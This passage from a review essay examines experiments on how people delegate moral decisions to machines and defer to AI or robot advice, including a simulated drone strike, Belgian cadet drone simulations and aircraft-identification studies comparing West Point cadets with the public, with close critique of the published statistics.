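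People who saw the moral labels chose lower settings than people who saw the neutral ones, even though they expected a given setting to pay more, especially at the dishonest end. This is evidence against the explanation that the word "cheating" put people off simply because it doesn't refer to earning more. People who saw the moral labels also rated a high setting as less morally acceptable, at 3.26 on average compared with 3.89 under the neutral labels. Reported guilt was low in every group.

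The experiment changed the labels at both ends of the slider, so it cannot show whether "honesty" attracted people or "cheating" repelled them. The moral labels may also have told participants what the researchers disapproved of, and some may have chosen a lower setting to make a good impression. Organisations might produce the same effect by naming misconduct plainly, but employees could have different reasons for complying when they stand to gain more than a few pence.

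Participants had to use the algorithm and received no advice from it, so the experiment measured how they instructed a machine, not whether they would choose to use one or follow its recommendations. Someone who chose "maximize honesty" relied on the algorithm to report the rolls just as much as someone who chose "maximize profit". The result shows that moral wording alone can change how people behave towards a machine, but the experiment did not test whether such wording makes them accept a classifier's answer more or less often.

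### Consulting, drafting and acting

People might want a machine's opinion on a moral matter even if they would never let it decide. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 adults in the United States and Britain first read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers had used each participant's answers to a questionnaire about values to build advisers whose decisions and reasons agreed with those values to different degrees. Participants then considered six new tasks. Three involved handling a conflict with someone close, a hostile public comment or an apology, and the others were choosing charities, screening job applicants and moderating online content. For each task, participants said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them.

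Participants wanted no adviser in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of those about acting, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 20 to 32). Both questions covered the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the gap. Participants also decided whether to let an adviser draft replies to five messages from friends, which they could edit before sending. They refused 27% of the time. This rate is between the other two, but the messages were different from the six tasks, so the ranking of drafting is less certain.

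Participants refused to let any adviser act about as often when the choice could harm others (40% of choices about donations, job applicants or moderation) as when it concerned their own personal communication (37%). People with stronger preferences among the competing values were more likely to refuse both advice and drafts.

All these choices were hypothetical, and participants did not see what the advisers would do in the new tasks. They had also just read 24 replies from AI advisers and chosen a favourite for each dilemma, with no option to reject them all, which may have made using an AI seem normal. The refusal rates themselves are therefore less informative than the difference between refusals to consult an AI and refusals to let it act.

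Moral advice may sway people even when they make the final decision themselves. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 165 people to several groups that answered 18 dilemmas like the trolley problem. Some groups first heard answers from what they believed was an AI, with or without brief reasons. Another group first heard answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers had scripted answers that went against the usual moral view.

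Venerina and colleagues report that the AI influenced people more when it gave reasons (*p* = 0.001), and that its influence was then comparable to that of the six actors. Their description of the measure is confusing, because they count closeness to a control group's answers as conformity, although the scripted advice was supposed to contradict that group's typical answers. The experiment suggests that people do not automatically dismiss a machine's moral opinion, but participants answered only after hearing the advice, so it cannot show how often they changed their minds.

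### Why people object to moral machines and still use them

The conflict is partly explained by the different alternatives the experiments offered. Bigman and Gray asked people to judge machines as moral decision-makers in general. Hüholt gave people a decision they could keep or delegate, and most kept it. A person can think that humans should make moral decisions, prefer to make their own, and still choose a machine over a random stranger when they don't want to decide. Hüholt suggests that people offered a human delegate may think that if a human has to decide, it should be them.

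This could also explain why real consequences in the donation experiment had the opposite effect to severe ones in the Wolfsburg company experiment. The Wolfsburg students turned to the human more often when the company's survival was at stake, but that human was an experienced consultant with a stated record of success. Hüholt's human delegate was an anonymous participant with no special knowledge. People may become choosier about which human decides as the consequences grow. Researchers could test this by adding a respected expert on charities as a third possible delegate. If real donations increased delegation to the expert and reduced it to the anonymous participant, the participant's lack of expertise would explain the reduction better than a general preference for machines.

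Hüholt's participants were more willing to use an AI when the donation was real than when they only imagined it, but by less than four percentage points. That difference between what people say and what they do is too small to turn a widespread objection into a preference. Growing familiarity with AI may have made people more accepting, since Gogoll and Uhl published their results years before ChatGPT existed. But Feier and colleagues found no aversion to the algorithm in 2019, also before ChatGPT. They had replaced the earlier mathematical task with an image-recognition task and had shown people how often the algorithm failed, so the task and the information may matter as much as the date.

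Personal gain seems to influence what people ask a machine to do more than whether they use one. The dial that produced the most cheating attracted no more users than the strict rules did. After doing the task themselves and through both kinds of agent, 74% of participants in the later experiments by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves in future. In the dictator game, by contrast, people accepted a long delay to involve ChatGPT. One difference is that an honest person could report die rolls without discomfort, whereas everyone in the dictator game had to decide how much to take from someone else.

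The victims also varied. A cheat in the die task took a few cents from the researchers, a tax evader took money from the Red Cross, and a selfish player in the dictator game took it from another participant. Nobody has compared these victims while keeping everything else the same, and all of them lost only money. People deciding whether someone lives or dies, as in a simulated drone strike, might feel a stronger duty to decide for themselves or a stronger wish to avoid the decision.

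Delegation can hide a choice in two ways. People may be unsure what the machine will do, or they may not have to say what they want. The evidence favours the second explanation. When Engelmann and colleagues removed the uncertainty, people asked for just as much cheating, but they asked for less when it was labelled as cheating. Requests written in plain language also fit this explanation, since they were about as honest as the explicit rules and far more honest than the dial settings. Making people state their request openly may therefore discourage misuse more than explaining how the machine will carry it out.

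## Random advice in a simulated drone strike

In the experiments on donations, dice and dividing money, a bad decision could at most cost other people money. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine that lives depended on their answers. Participants identified enemies and civilians, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. The robot's opinions were random, but participants usually changed their answers when it disagreed with them.

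### One trial, from eight photographs to a missile

Each participant sent a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings, one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Four photographs carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde (~), which meant civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen. Participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

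Participants were therefore trying to remember a symbol, not judging from people's appearance or behaviour whether they were combatants. Holbrook and colleagues say they intended only to make a hard decision feel grave, not to imitate real military procedures.

The robot then gave its own answer, which agreed with the participant's on half the trials, regardless of who was right. Participants again identified the target and rated their confidence. The robot commented once more, perhaps thanking them for changing their minds or repeating its objection. Participants then chose to fire or withdraw, and saw the site explode if they fired.

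Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also told participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not protect them by never firing. In interviews and questionnaires afterwards, participants said they had taken the task seriously.

Participants never learned whether they had been right, because Holbrook and colleagues wanted to reproduce decisions whose outcome is unknown at the time, such as choosing which casualties to treat first. Participants therefore could not judge the robot by its track record.

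### How often people gave way

The first experiment had 135 undergraduate participants. About half sat opposite a life-sized humanoid robot, and the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The second experiment had 423 participants in the United States, who did the task online with one of three virtual robots.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
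| Changed their identification after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Made a decision on force that contradicted their first identification, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Second identifications that were correct, after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The percentages in the first row are switch rates, the share of disagreements in which people gave way to the robot. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a news release from the researchers' university, describes them as about two-thirds of *people* letting the robot change their minds. But the same average could arise if everyone gave way in two-thirds of their disagreements, or if a third of people never gave way and the rest always did.

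The decision on force came after the second identification and usually matched it, so it does not independently confirm the switch rate. In the first experiment, however, people acted against their first identification slightly more often than they changed it, so some must have kept their answer and then acted against it. The robot's second objection may have persuaded them, or they may have said "enemy" twice and still been unwilling to fire.

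The robot also affected people's confidence. When it agreed with them and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. When it disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by 8 or 9 points.

### What the advice did to accuracy

Random advice could do harm even though it was right half the time, because the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with the participant. There were only two possible answers, so in every disagreement one of them was right. In the first experiment, a participant who always kept their first answer would have been right in about 72 of 100 disagreements, while one who always switched to the robot's answer would have been right in about 28.

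Suppose that people were equally likely to give way whether they had been right or wrong. In the first experiment they would have kept 41.7% of their right answers and corrected 58.3% of their wrong ones, so their accuracy after a disagreement would have been

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.463,

or about 46%. The same calculation gives about 45% for the second experiment. Accuracy above these figures would mean that people gave way more readily when they had been wrong.

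Accuracy was higher in the first experiment, at 53.8%. If people's first answers were as accurate on the disagreement trials as overall, they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They could sometimes tell when the robot was right, but not often enough to make up for how often it was wrong.

In the second experiment, the reported accuracy of 41.3% is lower than it would be if people had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate. It implies that they reversed about 70% of their right answers and only 62% of their wrong ones. But Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to reverse right answers than wrong ones. In their regression, the odds of reversing a wrong answer (the chance of reversing it divided by the chance of keeping it) were about 2.1 times the odds of reversing a right one, compared with about 2.3 times in the first experiment.

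These odds can be combined with the overall switch rate to estimate what accuracy should have been.

| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| If people reversed right and wrong answers equally often | 46% | 45% |
| If they reversed wrong answers more often, as the regressions estimate | 54% | 52% |
| Reported by Holbrook and colleagues | 53.8% | 41.3% |

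The estimate is rough, but it matches the reported figure for the first experiment almost exactly and is off by more than ten percentage points for the second. If the regression and the 41.3% are both right, people's first answers were correct on more than 75% of the disagreement trials, compared with 65.0% overall. Chance is unlikely to produce such a gap over some 2,500 disagreements, so one of the published results for the second experiment is probably wrong, or the researchers calculated it in a way that the article does not describe.

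In the second experiment, accuracy after the robot disagreed fell by 24 percentage points according to the reported accuracy, but by about 13 according to the regression. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but the main finding holds because accuracy fell either way. Holbrook and colleagues report a loss of roughly 20% in both experiments, but this applies only to the trials on which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people nearly always kept their answers, so their accuracy barely changed. Over all 12 trials, accuracy in the first experiment fell from 72% to about 63%.

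### Human likeness and perceived intelligence

Holbrook and colleagues designed both experiments to find out which kinds of robot people trust. In the first, the robot's physical presence made no significant difference to how often people deferred to it. In the second, they compared the humanoid with two box-like machines that had cameras, one that spoke in the same conversational voice and one that showed its answers as text. People reversed 67.9% of their identifications when the humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when the talking box did and 65.1% when the box with text did.

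The researchers conclude that humanlike conversation modestly increases trust. Their statistical test compared the effect of each robot's disagreement, relative to its agreement, on people's behaviour, so the result also depends on the rare occasions when people abandoned an answer that the robot had supported. The reversals after disagreement are weaker evidence, because the box with text was nearly as persuasive as the humanoid with its face and gestures. The difference between them has a *p*-value of about 0.2, even if we treat every trial as independent, which exaggerates the precision.

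Perceived intelligence mattered more, and people who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way to it more often in both experiments. In the second, participants also rated how well they and the robot could do this particular task, giving the robot an average of 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people followed the robot because they thought it competent, and not just to be agreeable or obedient. That is plausible, but participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had let the robot overrule them may have rated it as more intelligent to justify their decisions.

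### Reluctance to abandon a "civilian" answer

People were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. In both experiments, the odds of reversing an "enemy" answer were about 1.6 times the odds of reversing a "civilian" one. When people decided whether to use force, the odds of acting against an "enemy" answer were more than twice the odds of acting against a "civilian" one. Holbrook and colleagues think this shows that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation, and suggest that unreliable advice to harm someone may be less persuasive than unreliable advice to hold back.

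Signal detection theory predicts that people who thought it worse to kill a civilian than to spare an enemy would behave this way even if they trusted the robot equally on every trial. The researchers tried to make the two errors equally serious by telling participants that spared enemies would kill civilians, but participants may still have felt worse about deaths they caused themselves.

### Whether it was a mistake to defer

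Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. They point out that the robot had admitted it could be wrong, and that people might have realised it was faulty when it disagreed with them half the time. *Overtrusting robots*, a review based on a workshop of robotics researchers, says the field has no shared framework for deciding what overtrust is. People plainly trusted the robot more than it deserved, but they may have made reasonable use of what they knew.

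Participants had some grounds for thinking that the robot was competent. It told them that it could process images of this kind, turned towards the photographs as if to look at them, and agreed with their answer in a practice trial. If a participant who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently, they should expect the robot to be right in about 78% of disagreements. Such a participant would do well to give way on most disagreements and keep their first answer only when they felt unusually sure of it.

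People's choices partly fit this rule. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after a disagreement had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In the second experiment, the averages were 67 and 50.

Participants also could not easily have detected that the advice was random from how often the robot disagreed with them. A person who is right 72% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate robot on about eight trials in 12, compared with six for the random one. But about one in six such people would agree with even the accurate robot on six trials or fewer. A person who was right only 55% of the time would expect to agree with the accurate robot on about 6.5 trials, which is too close to six to tell the difference.

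This means the result reflects less badly on the participants, but it is still worrying for an organisation that relies on them to catch a machine's errors. If operators get no information about an aid's accuracy and never learn how their decisions turned out, even sensible ones may follow a useless aid because it looks competent. Researchers could test how much that missing information matters by telling some participants that the robot is right half the time. If those participants still deferred to the robot in most disagreements, a reasonable belief in its ability could not explain the result.

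### What the missing comparisons leave open

The simulation had no low-stakes version, so it cannot show whether people relied on the robot more or less because the task was about killing. Describing the task as lethal would have reduced reliance if volunteers sorting photographs for a wildlife survey switched to the robot's answer in 80% of disagreements, but increased it if they switched in only 40%. The task was also designed to be hard, and Bogert and colleagues had found that people give any advice more weight on hard tasks. The high switch rates may therefore be due more to the photographs being shown for only 650 milliseconds than to the pictures of children.

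A low-stakes version would not be hard to build. Holbrook and colleagues could have kept their photographs, symbols and robot, and told half the participants that a tick meant deer and a tilde meant elk. *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, a study in which civilians and cadets made decisions as drone pilots, similarly used three stories with a similar structure. In the military story, participants could redirect a missile so that it killed one person instead of five. In another, the missile dropped water on forest fires and could hit five firemen. In the third, the drone was taking a census in a national park, and participants chose whether to photograph five people or one.

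The experiments also had no human adviser, and a stranger who claimed to have seen a different symbol might have changed people's answers just as often. No one answered twice without advice, either. People very rarely changed their answers after the robot agreed with them, but this only partly substitutes for a no-advice comparison, because agreement gives people a reason to keep their answers.

Participants were recruited as students earning course credit or internet users paid $4.50, not as soldiers or drone operators, and the researchers describe no bonus for correct answers. Training might make people more sceptical of a machine, or more used to following one. Participants also worked with the robot for only 12 trials. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, notes that most earlier research had also examined only short interactions.

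### Following a robot through smoke

An earlier experiment made the danger seem real. In 2016 Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner (who later worked on the drone simulation) and colleagues reported an experiment in which a robot guided 26 volunteers to a room in an office building. It guided half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot directed the volunteers to an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in.

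Unlike the drone participants, half of these volunteers had just watched the robot fail. They followed it anyway, so a bad record may not be enough to make people overrule a machine in an emergency. However, every volunteer went through the emergency, so the experiment does not show whether the smoke made them more willing to follow the robot. Some may also have guessed that researchers would not let a robot lead them into a fire.

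Such experiments are rare. Holbrook (2023) explains that it is difficult to stage an emergency that is convincing, safe and acceptable to an ethics board. His group has therefore been developing a virtual-reality version, which could make people feel threatened without putting them at risk.

### Belgian cadets and the number of allies at risk

Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have run similar simulations with future officers. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets play drone operators watching a radar display. If an enemy appeared and the cadet did not attack, five allies would die. On the trials the researchers called moral, an attack would kill the enemy but also had a 10% to 50% chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. The other trials had either no enemy or no risk to allies.

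Each cadet did the task with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the display only marked the area in which allies were at risk. At the next, it added a scale showing the size of the risk. At the highest, it recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected loss. For example, an attack with a 20% chance of killing 20 allies has an expected loss of four, so the system would recommend attacking to save the five.

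The level of help had no significant effect on how often the cadets attacked (*p* = 0.07), but the attack rate is a poor measure of whether they relied on the machine. Of the 15 combinations of risk and numbers on the moral trials, seven favoured attacking, seven favoured holding fire and one was a tie. A cadet who always obeyed the system would have attacked about half the time. The cadets as a group attacked on 54% of these trials, which could have happened whether they followed every recommendation or ignored them all.

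A better measure is how often the cadets chose the option with the lower expected loss. Over all trials, they did so 94.1% of the time with the least help, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with a recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was significant; the recommendation's improvement over the least help was not (*p* = 0.089). Salatino and colleagues still conclude that the recommendations changed the cadets' moral choices. The improvement over the least help may have been larger on the moral trials than the averages suggest, because on the other two kinds of trial the cadets already chose the option with the lower expected loss about 99% of the time. If the whole improvement came from the moral trials, it was about five percentage points there.

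The help had a clearer effect on how responsible the cadets felt than on their decisions, which changed little. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 84 with the least help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with a recommendation, although they made every decision themselves.

In a later experiment by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility (2025)*, cadets did a similar task without an AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. This design makes reliance easier to see, because following the two AIs would move the attack rate in opposite directions. The advice influenced the cadets' decisions on the moral trials, and they again felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

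## Identifying aircraft: the public in nine countries and West Point cadets

The drone volunteers and the Belgian cadets had to decide whether to attack. Two larger survey experiments gave participants a simpler task, which was to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the first experiment, a 2022 survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended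 university.

Real crews have both trusted automated identification when it was wrong and rejected it when it was right. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003, in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

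### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then identified ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. They could see enough of the first five of these to work out the answer, but could not always do this for the last five because one of the three features was completely hidden.

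After giving a first answer in each trial, participants usually received a second opinion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the opinion was right. On about one trial in nine, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

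The descriptions of the algorithm and the analyst used the same wording, so the comparison between them is fair. But participants never learned how accurate either adviser was, and they couldn't judge it from the descriptions, because advisers described as well tested and those described as still in testing were both right about half the time. Such advice disagrees with a person's first answer about half the time, however good that person is at the task.

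### How knowledge of AI affected switching

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it appropriately. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. To test the idea, they combined people's familiarity with AI, experience using it and answers to two quiz questions into an index of AI background.

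In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least AI background changed their answer on 20% of the trials with an algorithm's advice. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The curve was steeper for familiarity alone, rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a move from algorithm aversion to automation bias, and then to a more balanced use of AI.

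But the curve shows only how often people switched, not whether switching was the right choice. People at the far end of the curve switched least, at 16%, so if a rate of 20% indicates aversion, theirs should indicate even more.

Among people who had correctly identified fewer than three of the five practice aircraft, Horowitz and Kahn counted switches from a wrong answer to a right one and from a right answer to a wrong one. The share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling when to follow it, although the measure leaves out everyone who kept their first answer.

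The fall at the far end of the curve is also less certain than the rise. The published coefficients give the figure of 16% only at an index score of 1, but the highest score in the data summary was 0.86. At that score they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with the least background. The model's curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, while the simple averages peak near the average score of 0.22 and level out above about 0.31. Three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so few people contributed to the part of the curve where reliance is supposed to become appropriate.

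The researchers also fitted the curve only to trials in which the advice came from an algorithm. People with a moderate knowledge of AI may also have been more willing to take a human analyst's advice, in which case the curve would reflect openness to advice in general.

### Difficulty, testing and skill

People changed their answers more often on the harder trials, by 3.5 percentage points after advice from the algorithm and 4.1 points after advice from the analyst. This seems sensible, since they had less time and could not see every feature. However, the harder trials always came last, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the advisers could explain part of the increase.

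Skill had the opposite effect. Each practice aircraft that people identified correctly lowered their switch rate by about one percentage point. After advice from the algorithm, people who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, because people knew how well they had done, but it also measures ability.

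Describing the adviser as well tested raised the switch rate by 1.7 percentage points for the algorithm and 1.6 for the analyst. The effect for the algorithm seems to have depended on trust in AI. People who trusted AI more switched more often when the algorithm was described as well tested, while those with below-average trust responded much the same way whatever they read about its testing.

It is less clear whether people preferred the algorithm to the analyst. In one of Horowitz and Kahn's regressions, the switch rate was 4.5 percentage points higher on trials with advice from an algorithm than on all other trials, but the others included about 10,000 on which people received no advice and could not switch. If people had switched 23% of the time after either kind of advice, those trials would have lowered the comparison rate to about 18% and produced almost exactly this difference.

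Horowitz and Kahn also report that people switched most often for the analyst when the adviser was well tested, and most often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. Testing had almost the same effect for both advisers, so any such reversal must have been very small.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier trials with advice from an algorithm, where people could check the answer themselves.

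| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with an algorithm's advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice trials | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates in the last row are about twice those in the second because they exclude trials in which the algorithm was right. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. In both rows, the algorithm misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public.

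The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.01, after accounting for each person answering several times), but its size is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 such mistakes. The 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

Only people who were right at first could switch to a wrong answer, and the cadets were probably right more often. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. If people's first answers on the easier trials were as accurate as in practice, the public switched from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one in about 35% of the cases where they could have, and the cadets in about 11%. The true difference between the groups may therefore be larger than the published one.

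The experiment covered only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants could not revise their answer when no advice arrived, so Kahn and colleagues could not test whether cadets would also be better at noticing problems that an aid had missed.

### Why the rates of algorithm aversion look the same

The published counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm, or their conclusion that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

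The 1,592 and 516 trials are close to the total number of easier trials on which people should have received an algorithm's advice. The advice was correct on about half of them, or roughly 796 for the public and 258 for the cadets. The 718 and 229 supposed rejections are therefore about 90% of the trials with correct advice in each group. People could have disagreed with correct advice that often only if their first answers were nearly always wrong. The researchers seem to have counted everyone who didn't switch, including people who kept a correct answer when the algorithm agreed with it.

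Counting this way could hide a real difference between the groups. Suppose each group received correct advice on 100 trials. The public were wrong at first on 40 and corrected ten of those answers, while the cadets were wrong on 20 and also corrected ten. Both groups would be counted as rejecting correct advice on 90 trials, even though the cadets corrected half of their mistakes and the public only a quarter.

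Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the algorithm. But someone whose first answer matches the algorithm's has no advice to reject. To compare the groups, the researchers would need to count only the trials on which the advice was right and the first answer was wrong. They already have the data to do this.

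### How well tested the adviser was

The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's testing than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers on 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and on 4.6% when it was still in testing (*p* < 0.001). They switched about equally often for the algorithm (6.5%) and the human analyst (6.1%). The comparable members of the public hardly responded to either description, switching on 11.7% of trials for well-tested advisers and 11.4% for those still in testing.

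The evidence that testing affected the two groups differently is fairly good. Testing raised the cadets' switch rate by 3.9 percentage points and the public's by 0.3, and a direct comparison of these effects gives a *p*-value of about 0.008. That calculation overstates the precision because it treats every trial as independent.

Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that people's expectations of a system match its accuracy. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, since extensive testing normally makes a system more reliable. In the experiment, however, the well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the others. The result therefore shows that cadets responded to a claim about testing, but does not show that they could recognise which adviser deserved their confidence. If a manufacturer overstated its testing of a system, people who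 responded to such claims might rely on the system too much.

These switch rates also conflict with others in the same paper. A summary of the data gives overall rates of 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in the text. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The counts for the easier trials do not resolve it, because they imply rates between the other two sets, very roughly 10% for the cadets and 14% for the public.

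The cadets switched less often than the public in all three sets of figures, but the level of reliance depends on which set is correct. If the higher figures are right and people switched only when the advice contradicted them, the public switched in about 46% of disagreements and the cadets in about 28%. With the lower figures, these shares would be about 23% and 13%. All four shares are below the 58% and 67% in the drone simulation, where the photographs appeared for only a fraction of a second and the adviser was a talking robot in most versions.

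### Whether training explains the difference

The aircraft experiment did not train anyone to use AI. It compared two existing groups that differed in many ways, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as evidence that training works. The idea is plausible, since West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues argued in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, better design and better procedures.

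The cadets' skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. Even in the practice rounds, the public was right only 52% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between "friendly" and "enemy". People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to insist on their own answer, but someone who has clearly seen an enemy's tail can reject an algorithm's "friendly" without knowing anything about AI.

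Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a large difference between the groups. But a score based on five aircraft is a poor measure of skill. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, luck accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the public's scores. A regression that adjusts for such an unreliable measure removes only part of the effect of skill. The researchers could reduce this problem by also using people's first answers on all ten later trials to measure skill.

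The results for human advice also count against an explanation based on AI training. The cadets' switch rate was 5.6 percentage points lower than the public's after advice from the algorithm and 5.0 points lower after advice from the analyst. If lessons about AI had made the cadets more careful, we would expect a much larger difference for the algorithm. The cadets seem to have been less willing to change their answers whether the advice came from the algorithm or the analyst, which fits greater skill or confidence at least as well. Military training could have given them that confidence, but that is different from teaching them the limits of AI.

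Three years also passed between the surveys. In that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people used it or something similar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person had probably not learned much about AI. Yet they attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of these tools since 2022. Members of the public who had seen a chatbot make confident mistakes might have treated the algorithm differently in 2025.

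The curve from the first study does not clearly predict the cadets' behaviour either. Their average score for AI background was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public. Kahn and colleagues infer that the cadets had moved further along the curve towards appropriate reliance. But the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, so it predicts that cadets would switch slightly more often than the public. The simple averages, which peak earlier, fit the researchers' interpretation better. The second study also weighted the parts of the AI background index differently, which makes it hard to place the cadets on the earlier curve. In that study, AI background had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice.

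Participation was also voluntary. The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 (44.6%) completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points. Those who took part may have been more conscientious or more interested in AI than those who did not. They may also have made more effort than people answering a commercial survey, because the invitation came from the course director. The cadets attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and the researchers did not adjust for nationality.

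General scepticism about AI is another possible explanation. *Bias in the Loop*, a study of how people review AI suggestions, found that sceptical participants detected the AI's errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. The West Point cadets were more doubtful than the public about AI's accuracy. Among the public, agreement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets disagreement was ahead by 6.9 points.

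However, the cadets were also more excited about AI and more convinced of its benefits. On an overall trust scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, and people's scores did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. A general measure of trust may be too broad here because it combines enthusiasm for AI with belief in its accuracy, and someone can be excited about AI but still check its answers.

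Researchers could test whether training works by randomly assigning some new cadets to a course on AI decision aids and comparing them with others who had not yet taken it. Both groups would have similar skill, motivation and experience of chatbots. Even a positive result might not apply to the rest of the armed forces. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

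### A military task without a civilian version

Every participant in both studies identified military aircraft, so neither study can show whether the military setting changed how much people relied on advice. Horowitz and Kahn mention that earlier research found people more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, but their experiment did not test this. They list the lack of a non-military scenario as a limitation and suggest that future studies include one.

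Researchers could add a civilian version by telling half the participants that they were sorting aircraft from two airlines for a museum, while keeping the same pictures, three features, time limits and advice. If people followed the algorithm less often when the labels were "friendly" and "enemy", the difference would be due to the description.

They would also need to report results for the two labels separately, which neither study does in its main results. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy could lead a crew to shoot down its own side, while the opposite mistake could let an attacker through. In the museum version, participants would have no such reason to favour one airline over the other.

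Giving both versions to cadets and civilians would also help clarify the role of training. The cadets may have been careful because they expected to make decisions like these in their careers, whereas the civilians may have treated the task as a picture puzzle. If so, the gap between the groups should shrink when the aircraft belong to airlines, but it should stay about the same if the cadets were simply better at recognising aircraft.

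## Military tasks in which the risk or the civilian harm varies

Other experiments used only military tasks and varied what was at stake, such as how many civilians a strike would kill or what an AI system was for. They can show whether people treat an aid differently as the possible harm grows, but not what effect a military label has, because every participant saw one. Some of these experiments tested serving military personnel.

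### Approving strikes with more or less collateral damage

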